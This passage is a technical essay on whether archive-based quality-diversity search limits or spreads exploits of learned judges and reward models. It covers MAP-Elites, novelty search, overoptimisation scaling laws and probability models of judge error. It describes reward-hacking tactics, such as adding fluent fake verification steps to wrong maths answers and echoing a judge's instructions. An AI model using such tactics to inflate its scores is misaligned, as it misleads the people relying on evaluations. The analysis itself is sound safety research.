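# Does diversity-driven search reduce or multiply exploitation of learned judges?

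## How archive search works and what a learned judge does in it

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that look for the best solution of each kind instead of the best one overall. These methods keep an archive of solutions and make new candidates by altering solutions already in it. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, which borrows mutation and selection from biology. Much of the early work was on robots and mazes, where a formula or a simulator could measure a candidate's quality. Researchers have since used trained models to judge quality, which lets the method work in domains like fiction, where nobody can write such a formula.

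*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a search of this sort over very short stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote the stories. The researchers asked a second, larger model whether each was a high-quality story with those two characters, and computed a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second model also placed each story on a range from horror to romance, which the researchers had divided into 20 compartments. Over 2,000 rounds of writing and scoring, the archive kept the highest-scoring story for each compartment.

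The scoring model makes mistakes, and a story that scores well because of a mistake rather than its quality is an exploit. Human raters in that study stopped agreeing with the scores near the very top. An archive might contain the damage, since one overrated story fills only one of the twenty compartments. But it might also multiply exploits, because the search picks a winner by the same faulty score twenty times instead of once, and any winner can become the basis for further stories.

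### The MAP-Elites algorithm

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed account of MAP-Elites, the standard quality-diversity algorithm. The user supplies a function $f(x)$ that scores a solution $x$, and a function $b(x)$ that returns its descriptor, the measured features that decide what kind of solution it is. For a robot design, the score might be speed and the descriptor height and weight. The user then divides each feature into intervals, which turns the space of descriptors into a grid of cells. Each cell holds at most one solution, its elite, the highest-scoring one found so far for that cell.

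```
archive = empty grid

repeat G times:                      # start-up
    add(random solution)

repeat until the budget runs out:    # main loop
    parent = elite from a randomly chosen filled cell
    add(varied copy of parent)

add(x):
    score = f(x)
    cell  = the cell that contains b(x)
    if cell is empty or score > score of its elite:
        store x and its score in cell
    else:
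        discard x
```

Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the parent, however low its occupant's score. A new candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell. The search cannot aim at a particular cell, because nobody knows a candidate's descriptor before evaluating it. A candidate meant to improve on one cell's occupant often lands in another cell, where it may still be useful. Some cells stay empty, either because no solution has those features or because the search never found one.

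The "varied copy" can come from any process that produces something similar but not identical. For robots, the process is usually a random change to a list of numbers. In the story search, the researchers put three stories in a prompt and had the language model continue with a fourth. The loop has changed little, and *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it to evolve questions for training a language model.

### A small grid worked by hand

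Suppose an archive sorts stories by genre (romance or horror) and by ending (happy, open or tragic), which makes six cells. A language model scores each story from 0 to 10. The search starts with two stories and runs for five steps. The scores are invented for this example.

| Step | Parent | New story | Its cell | Score | Result | Filled cells | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | romance, happy | 6 | enters | | |
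| Start | none | B | horror, tragic | 5 | enters | 2 of 6 | 11 |
| 1 | A | C | romance, tragic | 4 | cell empty, enters | 3 of 6 | 15 |
| 2 | B | D | horror, tragic | 7 | replaces B | 3 of 6 | 17 |
| 3 | C | E | romance, happy | 5 | loses to A, discarded | 3 of 6 | 17 |
| 4 | C | F | horror, happy | 9 | cell empty, enters | 4 of 6 | 26 |
| 5 | F | G | romance, tragic | 8 | replaces C | 4 of 6 | 30 |

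Story C entered the archive with the lowest score there because its cell was empty. The search discarded Story E, even though it scored higher than C.

The last two columns correspond to the usual measures of an archive. Coverage is the fraction of cells that hold an elite, here 4/6. The QD score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley set out in *Quality Diversity* (2016), is the sum of the elites' scores over all $t$ cells:

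$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the best score found in cell $i$, and 0 if the cell is empty. The formula assumes that scores are never negative, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the total. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) therefore offsets the scores by the lowest one.

An archive can have full coverage but a QD score well below the maximum. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on simulated robots in a maze, with 1,024 cells and a top score of 1,000 in each. Three runs filled every cell but had QD scores of only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, because many of the elites were robots driving around in a dead end.

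The search in those mazes optimised a hand-written measure, the straight-line distance to the goal. The researchers calculated the QD score from a different measure, the distance a robot would have to drive around the walls, which no algorithm had access to during the run. The QD score was therefore an outside check, meaning an evaluation the search did not optimise. In the story study, the QD score summed the same model's scores that the search had been pushing up, so it would rise whether the stories got better or the model overrated them. The researchers in that study therefore had people rate a sample of elites and computed a second, "human" QD score from the ratings.

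### Single-objective search and novelty search

Single-objective search keeps only the solutions with the highest overall score. For comparison, the story study included a search of this kind, which kept the 100 highest-scoring stories regardless of genre and wrote new ones from them. In the worked grid, a search that kept only its top two solutions would have dropped C at step 1, so it would have had to produce F, a descendant of C, from some other solution.

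Mouret and Clune compared the two approaches on a hand-written measure. Small neural networks classified eight-pixel images by whether both halves contained a target pattern, and the score was the percentage classified correctly out of all 256 possible images. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites was better even at finding the single best network, which was the other search's only objective. Mouret and Clune attributed this to deception, in which gradual improvement on a correct objective leads away from the best solution.

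The same advantage is harder to interpret with a learned measure. The archive of stories also often reached a higher top score than the pool of 100 when cells were divided by ending, but the pool more often had the higher top score when cells were divided by both genre and ending. A stronger optimiser of a faulty score should find both better stories and better exploits, and nobody can tell from the score alone which it has found.

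Novelty search goes to the other extreme and rewards a candidate only for being different. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed it on the argument that an objective can mislead the search for its own goal. The reward is usually the average distance from the candidate's descriptor to its $k$ nearest neighbours among earlier and current solutions:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(b(x),\, b(x_j)\big)$$

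This search has no quality score to exploit, although a faulty descriptor could still make old behaviour look new. MAP-Elites falls between the two approaches. It accepts any solution into an empty cell, as novelty search would, but replaces the solution in a full cell only with one that scores higher.

### Learned judges and exploits

A learned judge is a trained model whose output is used to measure how good a solution is. It may be a classifier, which returns the probability that, for example, an image belongs to a given class, or a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give an answer a single score. Increasingly, it is a general language model with written instructions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) prompts Claude Opus 4.1 to write a critique of a story of around 1,000 words and then give a score from 0 to 100, precise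 enough that a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

The remaining kind is the surrogate model, which predicts the result of an evaluation that would take too much time or computation to run every time, such as a long physical simulation. According to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, archive searches have used surrogates to predict scores since 2017 and descriptors as well since 2020. Unlike a prompted language model, which needs only the prompt, a surrogate needs training data from its own narrow domain.

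All of these reduce something complicated to a single number, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The judge may leave out a requirement, or it may try to assess the requirement and get it wrong. Neither flaw has to matter by itself, because a single number can still rank solutions well for a particular task. The flaws become a problem when something optimises the number. Keeping the high-scoring solutions, as the `if` line in the pseudocode does, is enough to make a rare error common, even if the optimiser has no representation of the judge's weakness.

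The story researchers tried a different judge on short opinion pieces. It turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scored the text by how close its embedding was to that of a query, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts were very similar to the query itself but were poor opinion pieces.

Where a task has checkable answers, the definition of an exploit can be exact. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied judges that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. They took a correct solution $x$, applied an edit $\tau$ and defined the gain of the edit as

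$$\ell(x,\tau) = \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ correct},\ \tau(x) \text{ wrong}\}\times\max\big(0,\ S(\tau(x)) - S(x)\big)$$

where $S$ is the judge's score for the whole solution, between 0 and 1. The first factor is 1 if the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one and 0 otherwise. The second is the rise in the score. An edit is an exploit if its gain exceeds a chosen threshold.

The successful edits mostly gave a wrong answer and then added fluent "verification" steps. This worked because the solution's score was the average of its step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$ changes the overall average by $\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r)$, so padding raises the score whenever the added steps average higher than the existing ones. Using the lowest step score instead of the average prevents this, since added steps cannot raise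 a minimum, but an edit that rewrites the weakest step still can.

Stories have no answer key, so for them the first factor has to come from human readers or some other outside check.

### Where a judge enters the algorithm

Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, state the goal of the search as finding, for every descriptor value $b$, the solution with the highest score among those that have that descriptor. With a hat over each function that a trained model may supply, this becomes

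$$x^*_b = \arg\max_x \hat f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat b(x) = b$$

An error in $\hat f$ lets a worse solution beat a better one in the same cell. An error in $\hat b$ puts a solution in the wrong cell, which may be empty or hold a weaker solution.

Many searches use a model to assign either the score or the cell, but not both. In Shihab and Afrin's search, a judge supplied the score, and the cells recorded which of five kinds of edit the program had applied and at which of five sizes. The program made the edits itself, so both were known for certain. In the story study, one model supplied both the score and the cell. Equal steps in the model's output did not match equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the two ends of the range.

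A model can also replace the grid. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a search for varied recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is new enough to enter. After about 100 evaluations, the archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries hardly changed. According to the paper, this was probably because new entries differed from their neighbours but lay inside the region the archive already spanned. The number of entries was therefore a poor measure of their variety.

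### Three ways to count exploitation

In the worked grid, suppose human readers marking on the same scale give A a 6 and D a 7, as the model did, but give F only 2 and G only 3. The model overrates F and G because both repeat phrases from its instructions.

Two of the archive's four elites, F and G, are exploits, but they count as one distinct exploit because G inherited its trick from F. The best elite's score exceeds its true quality by 9 − 2 = 7. By the readers' marks, the archive's QD score is 18, not 30. A single-objective search that ended up with F and G as its top two would have a share of 2 exploits out of 2, but also one distinct exploit and an excess of 7. Compared with that search, the archive halves the share of exploits and leaves the other two measures unchanged, so whether it reduced exploitation depends on the measure.

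Shihab and Afrin's results show that the counts disagree on real judges. Against the judge Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with step scores averaged, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294. Against a second judge, from the RLHFlow project, it found hundreds of score-raising edits and filled all 25 cells, but the largest gain was 0.005. The second judge looks worse by the number of cells with exploits, but the first judge's largest error is more than fifty times as large.

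The same experiment compared search methods on the Qwen judge. At an equal budget, single-objective search found exploits in 12% of the cells and MAP-Elites in 40%. This gap is limited evidence that diversity multiplies exploitation, because the search used the exploit gain itself as its score. The archive was therefore set up to collect the judge's errors, and a search for good solutions might behave differently. Random edits and a plain enumeration of the grid also both reached 48%, so searching widely was enough to find exploits across many cells, with or without an archive.

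The number of distinct exploits depends on how different two must be to count separately. In a later run of the same study, the search found 20 exploits, all of them verification padding. *HARVE* (2026) sorts the ways of fooling reward models into 13 types under five headings, and puts made-up sources, legalese padding and citation inflation under the same heading. An archive with one of each therefore holds three distinct exploits if counted by type and one if counted by heading. The count also depends on how large a gain an exploit must produce. When Shihab and Afrin raised the required gain from 0.01 to 0.2, the fraction of maths problems on which they found an exploit fell from 15.0% to 2.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of such behaviour state the unit they count and their rule for calling something an exploit. Without both, figures from different studies are hard to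 compare.

The amount by which the best score exceeds true quality can grow as a run goes on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its output for another to grade, and the grade kept rising while true quality fell. Measuring this excess requires knowing the true quality or having a decent estimate of it.

When evaluations are noisy, a robot may score well once by luck, so *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes re-evaluating each cell's elite, typically 50 times, and building a corrected archive from the averages. The drop from the recorded best score to the corrected one is close in form to the excess. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive illusory when its elites turn out not to belong in their recorded cells. The term applies equally well to recorded scores that re-evaluation doesn't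 reproduce.

Repeating the evaluation exposes scores that were high by luck, but not consistent errors. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by no more than one point, so repeating the rating would have done little to reveal a poem it consistently overrated. A second model may not catch the error either. Every exploit that Shihab and Afrin found against the averaged Qwen judge also raised the RLHFlow judge's score, if only slightly, and 93% of those found against RLHFlow worked on Qwen.

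## Why objectives mislead search, and whether that covers a wrong score

If a judge makes consistent errors, one remedy is to let its score guide the search less. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search goes furthest, ignoring quality altogether while it looks for solutions. But it was addressing a different problem, because the score in their experiments was correct and searches failed by following it.

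### The argument against objectives

Single-objective search relies on scores rising as candidates get closer to the goal. Lehman and Stanley object that the steps leading to a goal often don't look like progress towards it. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push your fingers further in, which would lower any score based on how close they are to being free.

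Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps stepping stones. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a formula that rewards the right ones, because that would require knowing the route in advance. They therefore reward any behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour, since it might be a stepping stone.

They argue that such a search need not wander forever, because many different control programs produce the same behaviour and physics limits how many behaviours there are. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways before it has to stay upright for a while to do something new. Their algorithm also began with small neural networks and added connections over time, so it tended to try simple behaviours before complicated ones.

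Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the argument to science, schools and careers. One of the book's examples is the vacuum tube, which the first computers needed but nobody had developed with computers in mind. The claim applies only to ambitious goals, so a manufacturer who wants to raise efficiency by 5% can aim for that directly. The historical examples are weaker evidence than the experiments because they are successes chosen in hindsight and don't show how often undirected exploration led nowhere.

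### The maze experiments

In the main experiment of 2011, a simulated robot had a fixed time to get from the start of a maze to the goal. A neural network steered it, using six distance sensors and four sensors that worked as a compass towards the goal. The objective-based search used a hand-written score,

$$f = b - d$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. Novelty search instead rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished. Both used the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings, and a control version gave every robot a random score.

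Both mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal. In the hard maze, the real route also passed through places that scored much lower than the dead ends. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

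On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while the objective-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, scoring by distance to the goal worked no better than scoring at random. Every version of the algorithm protected unusual network structures from competition, so that kind of diversity was not enough to escape the dead ends.

Another version rewarded robots for finishing at an unusual distance from the goal, rather than close to it, and solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Distance was therefore a more useful measurement when the search did not try to minimise it.

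The last row of the table shows a limit of novelty search. With two outer walls removed, a robot could drive off into empty space and finish somewhere new without having learned anything about the maze. In that setup, novelty search did not do significantly better than objective-based search.

The result was less dramatic on a harder task. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, running novelty search and a search that rewarded distance 50 times each. The best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the distance-based search. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better", and note that it has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one.

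### A misleading slope and a wrong maximum

The maze score was correctly highest for a robot standing on the goal, but it was deceptive because small improvements led into a dead end. A learned judge can have a different fault. Its score $f(x)$ is wrong, in the sense used here, when the solution with the highest $f$ has poor true quality $q(x)$. Even a perfect search would then return a bad solution.

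Suppose there are seven possible solutions in a row, and a search can move only one place at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| True quality, if the score is correct | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| True quality, if the judge overrates position 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A single-objective search that starts at position 1 and moves only to higher scores stops at position 3. A search that keeps a solution for every position gets past the low-scoring positions and reaches position 7. Diversity therefore raises the true quality of the top scorer from 4 to 9 if the score is correct, but lowers it from 4 to 1 if the judge overrates position 7. Each search makes the same moves in both cases because its moves depend only on the scores.

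The maze results are therefore not evidence that diversity protects against a faulty judge, because a search that can cross low-scoring regions can also reach the exploits beyond them. But if the judge had overrated position 3 instead, the single-objective search would have ended on the exploit, while the wider search would have gone on to a genuine 9.

Even when position 7 is the exploit, the wider search has stored position 6, whose true quality of 5 is higher than that of anything the single-objective search found. But discovering position 6's true quality requires an outside check.

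### How much of the judge each method brings back

Novelty search doesn't select solutions by a judge's score, but it still needs a test for when to stop. Lehman and Stanley tested whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal, which a program can check exactly. If a learned judge tested a story or a picture instead, a solution that exploited the judge's errors could pass. But since the search would not have selected for the judge's approval, such exploits should appear only as often as the search for novelty happens to produce them.

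*Quality Diversity* notes that dropping the score loses the ability to specify in advance what is good and what is bad. MAP-Elites restores that ability, so a learned judge has influence in every cell.

The score has more influence over which solution is kept when scores vary widely within a cell. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with quality when finding new behaviour also tends to lead to better behaviour. One sign of alignment is that each behaviour has only a narrow range of scores. If the cells for a maze record where robots finish, every robot in a cell is about equally far from the goal, so the score has almost no effect on which one is kept. If the cells instead record how many legs a robot has, one cell can contain both good and bad walkers, and the score determines which one is kept. By 2016 most published applications used descriptors that were not aligned with quality.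 Genre in the story search is similar, since a romance can be good or bad. A judge's errors can most affect which solution is kept in archives like these.

### When diversity helps to reach a correct goal

MAP-Elites keeps much of novelty search's ability to get past dead ends, even though it uses a score. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) ran each method six times on each of 100 generated mazes. The score was again hand-written and based on the straight-line distance to the goal. MAP-Elites solved about 87% of the mazes. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 16%, and evolution strategies, which gradually adjust a handful of networks, solved 18% to 22%.

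Part of that gap comes from MAP-Elites keeping the solutions it finds. The evolution strategies came across a solution in 60% to 64% of the mazes, but usually moved on and lost it. Saving every solution they found would have closed more than half of their gap with MAP-Elites. Keeping solutions is an advantage of an archive when the score is correct. With a learned judge, the archive would preserve a rare exploit just as reliably, so the search would need to find it only once.

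The best method in the study capped the number of solutions instead of using a grid. Whenever the archive exceeded the cap, the method deleted the lower-scoring of its two most similar solutions. It also cut the archive from 72 solutions to 20 at regular intervals, which Feiden and Garcke found improved exploration. One version solved 94% of the mazes.

The QD score predicted these results poorly. Among the versions of MAP-Elites that Feiden and Garcke tried, those with the lowest and highest QD scores solved the same share of mazes. An archive can therefore gain QD score without getting better at escaping deception, even when the individual scores are correct.

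This benefit may not require an archive. Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, argued that researchers had been comparing quality-diversity search with too weak a baseline. A single objective often adds several sub-scores together, which loses information about what each candidate does well. They proposed comparing quality-diversity search with methods that keep the sub-scores separate.

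Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) then tested such a method in *Objectives Are All You Need*. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. They counted the squares visited in each part of the board separately, rather than across the whole board. They chose each parent by lexicase selection, which goes through these counts in random order and keeps only the candidates that did best on each in turn. A path that covered one corner perfectly could therefore become a parent even if its total was low.

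With the board split into 16 or 64 parts, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites with the same number of evaluations. It also found the best solution faster in a deceptive maze. In a maze without deception, where the aim was to reach many places using little energy, quality-diversity search generally explored better. These averages come from only ten runs of each method, but they suggest that explicit diversity is just one way to overcome deception.

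Splitting a wrong objective into parts would not correct it, since the parts still add up to the same total. It could also create another way to exploit the judge. If the judge scored a story's plot and style separately, a story that exploited only the style score could become a parent whenever style came first in the random order.

### A model of what people find interesting

The robots that left the maze and finished in empty space were new but not interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a general weakness of hand-written novelty measures, which a search can satisfy with endless trivial variations. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Instead, it proposes asking a language model what people would find interesting, since the model has learned from a great deal of human writing about what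 is interesting or boring.

They used the language model to choose training tasks for a game-playing agent. The basic method picked tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. The language model then marked some tasks as boring, which cut their sampling weight to a thousandth. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the list held 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks with the language model added, 9 with the basic method alone and 3 with tasks chosen at random.

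The game determined whether the agent had succeeded, so the language model could not inflate these results. In a comparison run that used ideal verdicts instead of the model's, the agent did about equally well. But the model was only sorting a fixed list, and no process was generating tasks to get favourable verdicts from it. The experiment shows that the model's judgements were useful, but not that they would stay reliable if a search optimised against them.

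Zhang and colleagues expect that it would not. They apply Goodhart's law to their own model and predict that any such model "will have pathologies uncovered" once it becomes the target. Their example is a task generator trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. A model of interestingness shares this weakness with a model of quality. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining their model on new human ratings as often as necessary.

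*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to decide which tasks enter an archive. A generator writes each new task as code, and the model compares it with the most similar archived tasks to judge whether it is interestingly new. The generator draws on archived tasks, so a dull task admitted by mistake can become the starting point for others.

### Control over an open-ended search

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), a paper about the risks of searching without a fixed goal, distinguishes what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. A wrong score is a gap between the first two. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again.

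In ordinary search, the reward is an attempt to describe the goal. In open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things indefinitely, the reward is often only a guess about what conditions will lead to good results. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of the results. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that such a search may be harder to control, because the designer influences its products only indirectly. This difficulty comes with the same freedom that let novelty search escape dead ends. Their argument is conceptual, and they say they can offer few confident recommendations.

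One of their suggestions is to guide open-ended evolution with models of human preferences, so a learned judge would again control selection. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance suited to an early stage of the search may stop working later, so people have to keep updating it. A judge trained before the search began could run into this problem as the solutions became less like its training data.

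Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a test of how well MAP-Elites can be controlled. The experimenter would give the algorithm a list of wanted cells and a list of unwanted ones. The algorithm would have to choose which elites to use as parents so that it finds high-scoring solutions for the wanted cells without ever finding one for an unwanted cell. The test would need a trustworthy score, since an exploit in a wanted cell would otherwise count as a success.

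## Keeping one winner per cell: the arithmetic of judge error

How much a judge overrates an archive's elites depends on how many candidates each elite beat and what kind of errors the judge makes. Simple probability models show the effect of each factor.

### Quality plus error

Suppose a judge gives each candidate the score

$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the candidate's true quality and $e$ is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the candidate. The judge can be right on average, so that $e$ averages zero over all candidates, and still be wrong on average about the winner. A positive error makes a candidate more likely to win, so selecting the highest score also selects for error.

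If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected error of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the matching formula for true quality. They interpret it as splitting selection between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the errors have twice the variance of quality, two thirds of a high score is error.

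Suppose there are 100,000 candidates whose quality and error are both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A single-objective search keeps the highest-scoring candidate of all 100,000. An archive divides them evenly among 1,000 cells and keeps the highest-scoring of the 100 in each. Scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the expected winning score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values, about 2.51 for 100 values and 4.39 for 100,000. Because quality and error have equal variance, half of each winning score is error on average.

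| | Single winner, best of 100,000 | Average elite, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Expected true quality | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Expected error | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The average elite has less error because it was chosen from fewer candidates, but its true quality is lower for the same reason. The difference is modest because $m_n$ grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard result that $m_n$ approaches $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for large $n$. Here, the winner of a pool 1,000 times as large has only 75% more error.

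The archive also contains the single winner, as the elite of its cell, so taking only the archive's top scorer gives the same solution with the same error of 3.1. The archive's QD score would be about 3,550, while the elites' true quality would add up to about 1,770.

A single-objective search can also keep 1,000 solutions. The 1,000 highest scorers out of the 100,000 would have an average error of about 1.9, compared with 1.8 for the elites. Most of the drop from 3.1 therefore comes from keeping 1,000 solutions instead of one, and sorting them into cells adds very little.

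### Rare exploits that beat everything else

Normal errors are seldom much larger than the differences in quality. A learned judge can instead be roughly right about nearly every candidate and badly wrong about a few. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, and that any exploit outscores every ordinary candidate. A cell's elite is then an exploit if at least one of the cell's $n$ candidates is, which has probability

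$$1-(1-p)^n$$

with $p = 0.001$. The single winner among 100,000 is almost certainly an exploit, since the chance that none of the candidates is one is about $10^{-44}$. With 100 candidates per cell, the probability for each elite is 9.5%.

| Candidates per cell | Candidates in total | Exploits among the 1,000 elites | Exploits among the 1,000 highest scorers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 95 | 100 |
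| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 632 | 987 |
| 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 993 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the 100,000 candidates include about 100 exploits. The archive loses about five of them because they share a cell with another exploit, so it again does hardly better than an undivided pool of the same size. Sorting into cells makes more difference with a million candidates. There are then about as many exploits as places, so exploits nearly fill the undivided pool. In the archive, many exploits fall in the same cells, and each cell keeps only one candidate, which leaves 368 cells with ordinary elites. At 5,000 candidates per cell, exploits take almost all of those cells too.

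The 95 exploits in the first archive are also its 95 highest-scoring elites. A user who picked the top 50 by score would get only exploits, while one who picked 50 at random would get about five exploits.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Both examples assume that quality and error are independent and that candidates spread evenly over the cells. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and departures from them can help or hurt.

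Some errors apply to a whole cell. If a judge overrates every romance by the same amount, that error cannot change which romance wins its cell, although it could decide the winner of an undivided pool. Suppose half the error variance in the first example is shared within cells and the other half differs between candidates. The average elite's error falls from 1.8 to 1.0 and its true quality rises to 2.0, while the single winner's error stays at about 3. This benefit of sorting into cells depends on the descriptor separating the kinds of solution that the judge treats differently.

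Dividing candidates into cells can also increase error's share of the variation in scores. When a descriptor is aligned with quality, in Pugh and colleagues' sense, the candidates in a cell are nearly equally good. If the standard deviation of quality within each cell is 0.5 instead of 1, and the error's remains 1, then 80% of the variation in scores is error. The winning candidate's error rises to about 2.2. The search loses little true quality by choosing the wrong candidate, but the archive's recorded scores are less accurate.

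The number of exploits is usually lower when candidates are spread unevenly across cells. Suppose 100 popular cells receive 910 candidates each and the other 900 receive only 10 each, for the same total of 100,000. The expected number of exploits among the elites falls from 95 to about 69, of which 60 are in the popular cells. If all exploits had similar descriptors and fell into the same ten cells, the archive could hold at most ten exploits.

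Inheritance, by contrast, can spread an exploit from one cell to others, because candidates in a real search are modified copies of elites rather than fresh random draws. The figure of 1 in 1,000 might then apply only to the start of a run.

### Overoptimisation without an archive

The best evidence on how selection affects a learned judge comes from searches without cells. Gao and colleagues optimised language model answers against reward models, and called the resulting decline in true quality overoptimisation. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. In the simplest experiment, called best-of-$n$, a language model wrote $n$ answers, and they looked up the gold score of the answer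 the proxy scored highest.

As $n$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level by $d=\alpha/\beta$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$. Training the language model by reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

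Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Under that model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if part of the gain is error. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or some other process was at work. Rare exploits are one possible explanation. Suppose ordinary candidates have the normal errors of the first example, and 1 in 1,000 candidates is an exploit that outscores them all and has an average true quality of 0:

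| Candidates | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

This reproduces the rise and fall, though it doesn't show that exploits caused the decline in the experiments. It also suggests that an archive could postpone the decline by dividing the candidates among cells. A single-objective search through 100,000 candidates is far past the peak, and its winner would have a true quality of 0. With the same candidates divided among 1,000 cells, each cell has 100 and is close to the peak, and the average elite would have a true quality of 1.6. But if the search ran ten times longer, the average elite's true quality would drop to 0.8 while the recorded QD score kept rising.

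Later work has found overoptimisation under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts on the answers followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature to exploit, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and notes that retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, with diminishing returns.

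The judge's size appears to matter more than the size of the system being judged, although the evidence is thin. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in its review that the finding that the judged language model's size matters little is based on only two sizes. It also cites work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than less capable ones.

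Aouad and colleagues asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They proved that the expected gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

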